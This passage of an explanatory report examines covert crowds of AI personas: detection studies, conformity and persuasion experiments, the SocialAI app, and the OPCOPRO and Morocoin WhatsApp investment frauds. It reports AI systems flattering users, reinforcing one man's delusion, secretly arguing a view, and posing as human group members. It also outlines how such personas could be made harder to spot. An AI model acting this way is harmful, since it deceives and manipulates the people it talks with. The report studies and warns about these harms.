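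Some readers are nevertheless very good at recognizing AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. The majority of a group of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection. Part of this success came from combining votes. If each reader was right 93 per cent of the time and they made mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 300 articles.

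Jones and Bergen found no such advantage for people who often used chatbots. The task may explain the difference, because an article gives a reader far more text than a chat message does, and its author isn't trying to pass as a teenager who uses slang. Most replies in a feed are more like chat messages than articles, so even experienced readers might miss a bot there.

### People mistaken for bots

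People also mistake other people for machines. *Who are you?* describes an earlier test in which interrogators judged real people to be machines 34 per cent of the time and recognised GPT-4 in about half of its conversations. If users had the same error rates on a platform where 7 per cent of their contacts were bots, as Ng and Carley found for people on Twitter, about nine in ten of the accounts they suspected would belong to people. Users are probably less suspicious in ordinary life than in a test that asks them to find machines, but they also put less effort into each judgement.

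*RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit posts about doubts over whether someone was a human or an AI. One, from a forum for users of the dating app Bumble, was titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". People also mistake AI for humans. Users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, have asked whether real people were secretly writing the replies.

On Twitter, calling someone a bot became a common way to argue. *You are a Bot!* (2023), the first large study of these accusations, used data going back to 2007 and warned researchers not to treat them as evidence that an account was automated. It also called for research on what happens to people whose opinions others dismiss as "bot chatter". After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if members no longer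 trusted that they were talking to people.

### Judging a group

People can sometimes detect a crowd run by one operator even when each message looks human, because its members may write alike, reply at the same moment or never disagree. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognise whole simulated discussions. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions with the same length and structure, one real and one written entirely by a language model. Participants picked the real one 61 per cent of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66 per cent) than against Llama 3 (56 per cent). The models had only brief instructions to behave like Reddit users, with no separate characters to play, so a more careful operator could probably have fooled more people.

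Bouleimen and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy as discussions got longer. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and close to chance with sixteen. Longer discussions should have been easier to judge, because someone who judged single comments correctly 56 per cent of the time, and could treat fifteen of them as independent clues, would be right about the whole discussion 68 per cent of the time. But comments from one model aren't independent, and a reader who finds the first convincing will probably find the others convincing for the same reasons. Participants may also have stopped reading the longest threads carefully.

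The researchers asked participants afterwards what had helped them, and analysed the answers of the 58 most accurate. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm. Around 19 per cent mentioned conformity, including too much agreement, and 14 per cent mentioned repetitive or unvaried language. The researchers didn't analyse the less accurate participants' answers in the same way, so it isn't clear whether looking for these signs improves judgement. Users of SocialAI have also complained that its replies sound alike.

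The participants read finished discussions, so the study couldn't test whether people notice suspicious timing. Operators can easily disguise their timing, as the Zurich team did with random delays. Members of r/changemyview also had little chance to compare the team's accounts, because they usually met one of them among many real people. The Notre Dame participants had a much better chance because they spent days among bots that shared ten characters and three language models, yet they still misjudged most accounts. But the researchers asked them to classify each account, not to judge whether the group as a whole seemed natural.

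No published experiment appears to have placed an unsuspecting person in a group made entirely of bots and measured how long they took to notice. The closest precedent may be the bulletin board troublemaker of the early 1990s, who became suspicious of his private forum because nobody else joined in.

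## What does a crowd of AI personas do to the person among them?

AI personas can influence people who know they are AI, and people who don't notice can still be unaffected. Most experiments so far have lasted less than an hour, and many told participants that the others were machines. The experiments suggest that a united group of AI agents puts real pressure on people, but there is little evidence that this pressure changes their opinions for long.

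### Ten minutes among thirty agents

For *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) built a website resembling X, with 30 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Before any participant arrived, the agents posted about universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) and reacted to each other's posts for ten rounds. Each of the 122 participants then entered a private copy of the site and had ten minutes to read, like, comment and form an opinion. The researchers made clear in the instructions that this was an experiment, and they explained the agents to participants in full.

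The experiment varied how polarized the discussion was and how many posts took each side. Half of the participants saw a polarized discussion, in which the agents held extreme views and wrote emotionally and with great certainty. The other half saw a moderate one, in which the agents admitted doubts and treated their opponents politely. Within each half, each participant's feed was either evenly split on basic income, 70 per cent in favour, or 70 per cent against. This made six groups of about 20 people.

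Participants rated the discussion on scales from 1 to 5. They found the polarized version much more emotional than the moderate one (3.58 versus 2.44) and more driven by group identity (3.00 versus 2.59), and they saw fewer expressions of uncertainty in it (2.07 versus 2.90). These gaps were 1.53, 0.73 and 1.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), and psychologists usually call a gap above 0.8 large.

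However, participants were rating the discussion, not their own feelings. Donkers and Ziegler had told the agents in the polarized version to write emotionally and without expressing doubt, so the ratings mainly confirm that people notice such a tone.

Participants' own opinions hardly moved. Average support for basic income fell by about 0.20 points on a five-point scale after the polarized discussion and 0.06 points after the moderate one. The difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.065). The biggest fall, 0.41 points, was among people who saw a polarized discussion with mostly hostile posts, a group of only about 20. The balance of the feed had no significant effect on opinions overall.

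A longer paper, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), concludes more firmly that the tone of the discussion influenced opinions, through a rapid reaction to the general atmosphere rather than deliberate thought. Like the shorter paper, it reports 122 participants and identical effects on perceived emotion, group identity and uncertainty, so it appears to describe the same experiment. If so, the influence on opinion is possible but unproven, based on the shorter paper's figures.

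The experiment also left out much of what a simulated crowd could do. The agents posted nothing new during the ten minutes, so none of them replied to what participants wrote. No participant faced a united crowd, because both sides were always present. Taking part was like reading an old argument between strangers, a much weaker experience than having thirty apparent neighbours reply.

### Pressure from a united group

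In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. On average, participants went along with the actors in 37 per cent of trials. People may conform because they think the others know something (informational influence) or because they don't want to stand out (normative influence).

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether AI agents have either effect. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Participants knew that the agents were AI. They heard the same arguments however many agents there were, so any difference between the groups should have come from the number of speakers.

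When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant's opinion moved towards theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. When a single agent made the same arguments, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did, although participants reported more pressure to agree. When asked directly, one person in the single-agent group said they had felt pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted because five unanimous opponents felt too pushy.

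Two details make the results on pressure less certain. A host agent sometimes pointed out that the others all agreed, which made at least two participants feel like outsiders. The people who met five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the other participants, and younger people tended to report more pressure from a group of that size.

Heaven banning more closely resembles the condition in which the agents shared the participant's opinion. Five such agents moved that opinion 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 points for three. A single agent moved it 0.25 points, which did not differ significantly from either result, so the experiment doesn't establish that five agreeing agents shift opinion more than one does.

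Participants also didn't treat the agents' agreement as better evidence. They felt more normative influence from a group, but not more informational influence. Song and colleagues think this is because people see AI agents as drawing on the same underlying system, so a second agent with the same view just repeats the first. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on disclosure, because someone who believed the agents were five strangers would have no reason to discount the last four.

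Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that AI advisers that agreed with each other had a much stronger effect on questions with a right answer. They asked 348 people to predict, from short profiles, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would commit another crime, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one or more AI advisers that were each right 70 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the results with three advisers.

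| Prediction | Switched to the advisers' majority view: all three agreed | Switched: one dissented | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: all three agreed | Kept: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Some of this switching was sensible, because the advisers tended to agree on easier cases and were more often right when they agreed. But participants who started with the correct answer were also far more likely to give it up when all three advisers were wrong. Unanimity mattered more than the number of advisers, since people did not consistently rely more on panels of five than on panels of three or a single adviser. The operator of a simulated crowd might therefore gain more from preventing dissent than from adding members.

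The order in which a group comes to agree may matter too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people chat in four rounds with three agents running on GPT-4o. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, one opposed and two supported the participant throughout. In the last, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. When the supporters changed sides, participants' confidence rose later but kept rising, as though evidence were accumulating.

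These results partly measure how far people moved in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the agents. Some participants checked the agents' arguments and became more convinced of their original view. Others suspected coordination because the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, so they resisted. Some dismissed the agents who supported them, calling them "yes-men", and took the lone opponent more seriously. Constant agreement may therefore be a poor way to influence people who suspect it is artificial.

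In these experiments, one person faced a group of machines. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) mixed people and AI in the same network without labelling which of them wrote each statement. The researchers gave each of 25 positions in a square grid a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and rewrote it. One network used 200 people, another used 100 people and an equal number of contributions from Grok, and others used only Grok.

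The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of the scores. It ended at 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one, where statements denying the link with disease disappeared altogether. Because variance can fall when one side disappears as well as when people compromise, the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI participants help people find common ground.

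The human and mixed networks each ran only once. The Grok networks ran 21 times under the same instructions, and their reported margin of error implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.25. Participants also had to guess what the group would accept, so their answers don't show whether anyone's own opinion changed.

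### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The best evidence on slow, hidden influence comes from a much larger trial with a single chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

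Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Some of that larger effect would probably have faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of a persuasive conversation's effect remained a month later. At that rate, 8 or 9 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than the stealth chatbot's 1 point.

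The effect of the open conversation fits other research. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But participants in such studies have agreed to sit through a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues argue that the results probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users have that conversation.

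This may also explain the gap Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* between strong results in studies and a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people elsewhere. Persuasive arguments have little effect if people rarely encounter them. The trial is reassuring about an assistant that occasionally slants an answer, but an operator who controls a whole feed can raise the subject without waiting for the user to do so.

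### Why a crowd might work differently

Suppose a cyclist joins a forum to discuss bicycle repairs, and the forum's operator wants members to oppose a new tax. A single chatbot used for this purpose would have to wait for the cyclist to ask about taxes, or change the subject and seem odd. On the forum, one AI persona can complain about the tax, another can agree, and a third can ask the cyclist for an opinion. The community then appears to care about the tax.

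The number of apparent speakers can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the cyclist knows nothing about whether the tax will raise repair costs, and thinks that any given member would judge this correctly 60 per cent of the time. One member's opinion should raise the cyclist's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. If n members agree and judge independently, the odds that they are right are

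(0.6 / 0.4)<sup>n</sup>

to 1. With five members, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. But if one operator wrote all five opinions, they are worth no more than one opinion, and the cyclist should stop at 60 per cent. The operator gains the difference by hiding the common source. The cyclist need not have reasoned badly to be misled.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. By this definition, five personas with one author are manipulative even if each argues fairly, because the cyclist can inspect their arguments but not how many people are behind them.

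A bot can also influence which people a user listens to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that placed a single bot arguing for accurate answers among human participants. About 70 per cent of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. Participants also tended to follow people whose views were closer to the bot's. This bot moved people towards the truth, but a dishonest one might mislead them in the same way, and several bots might more easily make one group of people seem the natural one to follow.

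There are also good reasons to expect a crowd to persuade less than an open chatbot does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came largely from giving people a lot of information quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A persona has to keep to those limits to pass for a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message, and much of a feed consists of fixed messages that the user scrolls past. People may also resist a crowd that pushes too hard, as some of Song and colleagues' participants may have done.

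It is therefore hard to predict from the chatbot trial even whether a crowd would do better or worse. An experiment could test this by keeping the messages the same and changing only their apparent source. Volunteers would use a working discussion site for several weeks, alongside other real people. Some would see ten comments a week on a chosen subject from one persona, some would see the same ten comments from ten personas, and some would see none. In each of the first two groups, the researchers would tell half the volunteers which accounts were artificial.

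Comparing one persona with ten would isolate the effect of the number of personas, and comparing informed with uninformed volunteers would show how much of the effect depends on deception. The group that saw no persuasive comments would be essential, because AI can shift people's opinions even without a persuasive aim. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model that had no instruction to take a side moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a control group.

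The uninformed volunteers would have to consent to some deception, which has precedents. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a real participant joined a video call with six people who seemed to be fellow participants but gave scripted answers, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The Zurich researchers did not have this consent from members of r/changemyview. Volunteers could agree in advance that some accounts might be artificial, but this would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary users.

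Such an experiment would also have to be large. It would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations between them, or fewer if it adjusted for their earlier opinions. Donkers and Ziegler had about 60 people in each half of their study. An effect as small as the stealth chatbot's would be almost impossible to detect in groups that small, even if it would matter in a close election.

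### A week with AI followers

SocialAI users choose to post to an audience of AI personas. The available follower types include supporters, haters and pessimists. Many personas reply to each post at once, and answering one of them brings more replies. When Yu and colleagues studied the app, it had no main feed to browse and the personas didn't talk to each other, so every exchange began with something the user had posted.

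Yu and colleagues first analysed 883 public comments about the app. Concerns about its wider effects appeared 238 times. The most common were that bots would drown out people online and that the companionship it offered was an illusion. Only 36 comments described support that people felt or expected from it, such as comfort or greater confidence. Short verdicts were more favourable, with 96 positive and 67 negative. But many commenters may have been reacting to the idea of the app rather than to using it.

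The researchers then asked 20 people who had never used SocialAI to try it every day for a week and keep a diary. At first, many enjoyed the attention. In their diaries, participants mentioned feeling supported 24 times, useful replies 20 times and feeling popular 17 times. One participant complained to the app about exam stress and found the positive replies encouraging. Another got so many AI replies that they wrote, "I feel like a celebrity". Some also got practical help, including a restaurant recommendation and questions about job satisfaction that one participant hadn't considered.

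The most common complaint, which appeared 80 times in the diaries, was that the replies were all alike. They arrived together, repeated each other's phrases and mostly agreed with the user. One participant chose different types of follower, hoping for more variety, but got similar answers and felt she had wasted her day. Another said he lost the desire to communicate because the agents only ever agreed.

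Participants also mentioned shallow emotional connection 41 times and tiredness 13 times in their diaries. One felt sad to be talking to "an empty set of bots" and felt lonelier than without the app. Others got so many replies that they stopped trying to read them. A few felt pressure because personas kept asking whether they had followed earlier advice, and some felt guilty that the app was producing so many replies for their amusement. Overall, the diaries contain 148 negative mentions and 75 positive ones.

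These are counts of mentions, so one annoyed participant could contribute several. The researchers recruited a small sample through an American university and participants' own contacts. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure loneliness before and after the week. It describes well what these people liked and disliked, but it can't show that SocialAI made anyone lonelier. Some participants even said using it made them more eager to meet people.

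All 20 participants also knew that their followers were AI, so the study can't separate disappointment with the replies from disappointment that they came from AI. This limits what it can show about a covert crowd. With better software, an operator could make the replies much less disappointing by giving the personas different opinions, spreading their replies over several hours, and letting them argue with each other. A user who thought the followers were people might also find the same encouraging words more comforting. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that people feel less supported when they know a message came from AI.

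Disclosure also protected the participants. They could stop at any time, and few seem to have found the app threatening. Someone who didn't know the crowd was artificial might decide that people are boring if it bored them, or see no reason to look for company elsewhere if it comforted them. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

### Flattery

Research on individual chatbots shows that people can enjoy flattery that harms their judgement. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers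 became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

This last result seems to conflict with the SocialAI diaries, in which participants tired of constant agreement. The length of exposure may explain the difference, since Cheng and colleagues studied brief exchanges and the diaries covered a week. People may also want agreement after quarrelling with a friend, but not in casual conversation, where they want something to respond to. If so, flattery might do the most harm when users ask a community whether they were right.

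Suppose someone describes the quarrel on an advice forum, and twelve strangers say that the friend was entirely to blame. Their replies would look like twelve independent judgments. Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that unanimity would make the shared judgment harder to resist, although their study tested predictions about strangers, and people may defend their own behavior more stubbornly. No published experiment appears to have compared one flatterer with many in a case like this, but it seems reasonable to expect at least as much harm from a convincing covert crowd as from one chatbot.

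### Delusions

The most serious reports concern people whose false beliefs grew during long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025, the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He became convinced he had discovered a mathematical theory with enormous practical consequences. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it repeatedly reassured him. He began to recover after describing the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

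Such cases show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not how often it causes one. People who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more, and no one can tell from a transcript what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. But psychosis and mania also occur among people who never use chatbots, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT.

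In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, and participants trusted AI more after these conversations than after ones where the model argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect. These were brief conversations about public events, and the beliefs involved were very different from clinical delusions, but the results suggest that it matters whether people ever receive a correction.

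A simulated community could make correction less likely. Brooks got a second opinion from another company's system. A forum user who asks a second member seems to be doing the same, but if the operator controls both members' accounts, both opinions come from the same source. A covert crowd could also include people who claim to have tested the theory, or other believers who offer friendship. A single chatbot that the user knows is a chatbot can't easily provide either.

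An operator would still control only what happened on its platform. Relatives, doctors and other websites could disagree, as Gemini did with Brooks, so the danger would be greatest for someone who had few other sources or had stopped listening to them. There is no known case in which a covert crowd of AI personas caused a delusion. In the one known scam that surrounded each victim with a fake community, the operators wanted money.

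## What happened when fraudsters built a fake community around each victim?

In October 2025, the security company Check Point found fraudsters luring people into a WhatsApp group about share trading in which most or all of the other members appeared to be fake. After weeks of friendly conversation, they steered their targets towards a worthless trading app branded OPCOPRO. Salmon (2026) reported the findings on 12 January in *AI-driven 'Truman Show' trading scam hits app stores*. Check Point named the scam after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that his town is a television set and his neighbours are actors.

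The fraudsters did not run WhatsApp, so they had less control over their victims than a platform would have over a heaven-banned user. Victims' conversations outside the group continued as usual.

### From a text message to a deposit

The fraudsters usually made contact by text message, posing as a well-known financial firm. They promised a return of more than 70 per cent on a "skyrocketing stock" and linked to a WhatsApp group. The firm confirmed to Check Point that it had nothing to do with the message. Other victims came through Google advertisements or Telegram.

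Moving victims to a private group made it easier for the fraudsters to contain doubt. A stranger who recognises a scam on a public page can post a warning, but the administrators of a WhatsApp group decide who gets in and can remove anyone who objects.

The group Check Point studied was in Hebrew and had about 90 apparent members. The two supposed experts who led it posted market forecasts and reports that they attributed to large banks, and they answered questions confidently. Check Point judged their profile pictures to be AI-generated and found no record of anyone with their names and jobs. For weeks, nobody asked the victims for money or personal details.

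Every day, the experts posted tables of profitable trades, and other members responded with delight. Nobody questioned the results or admitted to losing money. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a single dissenter makes people much less likely to follow a majority. Among 90 real investors, somebody would probably have missed the trade or lost money on it, and their complaints might have emboldened a hesitant newcomer.

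Some members also wrote to victims privately. They answered questions, showed off their own profits and encouraged the victim to take part. The same fraudsters probably controlled both these members' accounts and the experts' accounts. This could mislead even a cautious person, who might well ask an ordinary member before trusting the experts because the member seems to have nothing to sell.

The fraudsters had also prepared for victims who looked outside the group. Check Point lists five websites with OPCOPRO branding, along with press releases on sites that publish them unchecked. The experts could point to a company registration and to filings with American authorities. These records were real, but the company had supplied the information in them, and none authorised it to offer investments. Searching for the company's name was therefore a poor check, because the fraudsters had written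 much of what a search would find.

The experts waited until then to offer access to an "institutional" AI trading platform, which they said could return between 370 and 700 per cent within a few months. Victims installed the app from Google's or Apple's official store. It contained no trading software and only displayed pages from the fraudsters' server, so the fraudsters could show each victim any balance they liked. A store can't easily catch such an app by scanning for malicious code, because the app has hardly any code of its own. Google had removed it by the time Check Point published its report, but Apple had not. Fortune (2024) reported that fake trading apps had appeared in both stores before.

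The app asked for the victim's full name, identity number and a photograph of an identity document. Genuine brokers ask for the same things, so the request probably made the app look more respectable. The fraudsters could also exploit these details even if the victim never paid. Victims who paid, by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, saw trades and profits appear in their accounts, which encouraged them to send more.

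### The signs that exposed it

Check Point was already looking for a fraud, but a suspicious member could have noticed most of the same signs. Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others.

| What Check Point found | Could an honest group look like this? |
|---|---|
| Members had internet phone numbers that nobody could reach, and caller-ID databases gave unrelated names | One or two members might, but hardly a whole group |
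| Members' profile pictures appeared nowhere else online | Private people often have no public photographs, but prominent experts usually do |
| Messages were similar in structure, timing and tone, and nobody disagreed | Enthusiasts can sound alike for a day, but less plausibly for weeks |
| The experts announced trades only after the market had closed | Yes, but the results prove nothing, because anyone can pick a winner afterwards |
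| The experts reported trading VTRS, the drug company Viatris, at a price it never reached that day | Only by mistake |

The false share price is the most useful of these. Stock exchanges publish each day's highest and lowest prices, so a member could have checked the claimed price in a minute. Someone who finds that the trades are invented has good reason to leave, without having to settle the difficult question of whether the members praising them are human.

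Check Point also noticed that Arabic or English words sometimes turned up in the middle of Hebrew sentences, and that the messages arrived instantly, without typing errors or slang. These clues are less dependable, since a better language model or a more careful operator could remove them.

Other signs appear only when victims try to get their money back. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* that fraudsters often demand a fee or tax before they will release any profits. They may also send someone to collect cash, or tell victims to lie to their bank about a withdrawal. The SEC also warns that an app isn't necessarily legitimate because it is in a well-known store. It advises people to contact an adviser using the details in the firm's official records, not those in the chat.

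### What Check Point did not show

The evidence that OPCOPRO was a fraud is strong. The firm named in the text message disowned it, the app couldn't trade, and at least one reported price was false. There is weaker evidence that language models wrote the conversations. Check Point writes "we assess" when it makes that claim, and it does not report having seen the fraudsters' software or accounts.

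Most of the clues have explanations other than AI. A person using translation software could have produced the stray foreign words and stiff phrasing. Prepared messages would also arrive instantly and without errors, and people can invent share prices without AI. Together, the clues make it likely that the fraudsters used AI tools somewhere, but they can't show whether programs ran the conversations or people pasted in text that a program had written.

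Check Point is also inconsistent about how many members were fake. It says in one place that many participants appeared automated or centrally controlled, and in another that the group members were not real users. It also doesn't make clear whether each victim had a separate group. It describes the operation as a "personalized" Truman Show, but several victims may have shared the same 90 companions. In that case, the fraudsters built one fake community and let victims into it, which would have taken much less work.

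The report doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses. Some coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud*, cites a figure of $6.5 billion, but this is the FBI's total for all investment fraud in one year. OPCOPRO's share, if any, is unknown.

Later accounts add little independent support. Infosecurity Magazine states as fact that the members were AI-generated, but Check Point only inferred this. An OECD incident database entry, *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud*, mentions significant financial losses, but it is an AI-generated summary that relies on Check Point's findings.

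Check Point also had a commercial reason to present the scam as new and alarming. Its report promotes Harmony Mobile, its phone security product. The report warns at length that criminals could use victims' identity documents to break into the systems of the victims' employers, but it describes no case in which this happened.

### The Morocoin investment clubs

American regulators allege that a very similar fraud began in January 2024, almost two years before OPCOPRO. On 22 December 2025, the SEC sued three supposed cryptocurrency platforms, including one called Morocoin, and four "investment clubs" that operated as WhatsApp groups. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that the clubs recruited people through social media advertisements, some of which used deepfake videos of prominent financiers.

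Each club had a "professor", who commented on shares and the economy, and an "assistant", who dealt with members day to day. Both passed on trading tips that they falsely said came from AI "signals". Members posted screenshots of successful trades and praised the tips. The SEC alleges that at least some of these screenshots appear to be from people involved in the fraud. Others may have come from real victims, since their accounts also displayed invented profits. These victims would have been persuasive because they believed what they were saying.

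The clubs then promoted new cryptocurrency tokens from companies that did not exist. One investor handed $18,900 in cash to a courier, wired another $97,000 and supposedly borrowed $800,000 through the platform. She thought she had made more than $25 million. The loan and the profit were both fake, but the fraudsters used the loan as an excuse to demand repayment in real money before she could withdraw anything.

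At this stage, the clubs used members' loyalty to extract more money. One professor called repaying the loans "a battle to protect the reputation and value of the Wealth Club itself". An assistant warned that another club would go bankrupt if members didn't repay. The platforms also announced a fictitious SEC investigation that would freeze every account for about three years, and offered faster withdrawals for a fee. According to the SEC, some investors paid, but none of them got their money out.

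Washington State's financial regulator, the DFI, describes similar pressure in a WhatsApp group that recommended ordinary shares. When the price of one share fell, the leader condemned members who had panicked and sold, and promised lower commission to those who had held on. An investor in the group lost around $47,000 on the next recommendation.

The SEC puts the Morocoin losses at $14 million or more between January 2024 and January 2025. It has traced $7.4 million in cryptocurrency from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money from 26. Some people may have lost money both ways, so the total number of identified victims is between 57 and 83. The average loss was therefore between about $169,000 and $246,000.

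No court appears to have ruled on these allegations as of December 2026. Law360's page tracking the case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Morocoin Tech Corp. et al* (2025), lists only the original lawsuit. In *SEC v. Morocoin and the ‘Schrödinger’s Asset’ Dilemma*, the law firm McGuireWoods says a trial on the merits is unlikely because the defendants are all defunct companies. The firm accepts that the SEC describes serious fraud, but doubts that the fake tokens legally count as securities, which they must for the SEC to have jurisdiction.

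One of the clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, has already lost a separate case about false statements in a regulatory form. The SEC (2026) reports that a court entered judgment against it on 20 April and ordered it to pay a penalty of $1,182,254. This was a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant fails to defend itself. The SEC's case against NanoBit, another alleged fake trading platform, also ended in a default judgment in June 2026, 21 months after it began. If the Morocoin case ends this way too, the SEC will win without anyone having to explain in court who wrote the messages.

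Similar cases continue to appear. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports two lawsuits over the platforms Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which allegedly took more than $15 million. Supposed fellow investors in the WhatsApp groups boasted about their gains and urged others to join. According to FastBull, Singapore's police have also warned that the "successful investors" in such groups belong to the fraud ring.

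In a larger case, filed on 19 November 2026, the SEC alleges that eight entities stole at least $37 million from more than 1,500 investors. Romero (2026), in *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme*, reports that they worked in pairs of one fake adviser and one fake platform. Each pair vanished after about six months, and another replaced it. The advisers' phone numbers were often disconnected, as in the OPCOPRO group, and the SEC believes that the people named in the chats were fictitious. One investor allegedly lost close to $1.6 million, including a house and retirement savings. These allegations are also untested.

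### What does AI add?

Almost every part of the OPCOPRO scam also appears in the Morocoin allegations, including the private group, the invented experts, the happy members and the fake trading accounts. The SEC does not allege that any Morocoin members were bots. This casts doubt on Check Point's view that only automation makes this level of realism practical, because people have long been able to do most of the work themselves. But the comparison isn't strictly between people and machines, because the SEC doesn't explain how the fraudsters wrote their messages, and by 2024 they could easily have had help from a language model.

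A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that automation would help fraudsters most in private conversations with victims. Suppose a group has 90 fake members who each post three messages a day. One person writing a message a minute could produce all 270 by hand in four and a half hours, then paste them into any number of other groups. Private conversations take more work because each reply has to fit what the victim has just said. If 50 victims each expect 20 private replies a day, somebody has to write 1,000, which would take nearly 17 hours at the same speed.

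Language models also help fraudsters work in languages they don't speak. This may explain how the OPCOPRO group ran for weeks in Hebrew, though the foreign words in its messages suggest the method was imperfect.

It is unknown whether any of this makes the fraud more profitable. The Morocoin clubs allegedly took $14 million, but there is no comparable figure for OPCOPRO. Even a total wouldn't be enough, because a group that approached ten times as many people might earn more while persuading a smaller share of them. A useful comparison would include how many people joined each kind of group, how many of them paid, and how many staff the fraudsters needed.

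The most worrying change would be a separate group for every victim. The SEC has traced cryptocurrency losses to 14 people in one Morocoin club and 13 in another, so some real victims probably shared a chat. Anyone who failed to withdraw their money could have tried to warn the others, at least until an administrator removed them. A victim alone among 90 fake members would have no other victims in the group to warn or be warned by, though the fraudsters would lose the sincere praise of real victims.

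## How close is anyone to simulating a whole community around one person?

No platform is known to have secretly surrounded a user with an entirely simulated community, and the OPCOPRO fraudsters did it only within a chat group. But companies already use parts of this idea against people who break rules. Game companies show cheaters fake opponents, and phone companies connect fraudsters to fake victims. Researchers have separately built imitations of particular people and large crowds of AI personas. These parts vary greatly in quality, and none of them solves the problem that most people also talk to each other elsewhere.

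### Decoys and separate matches for cheats

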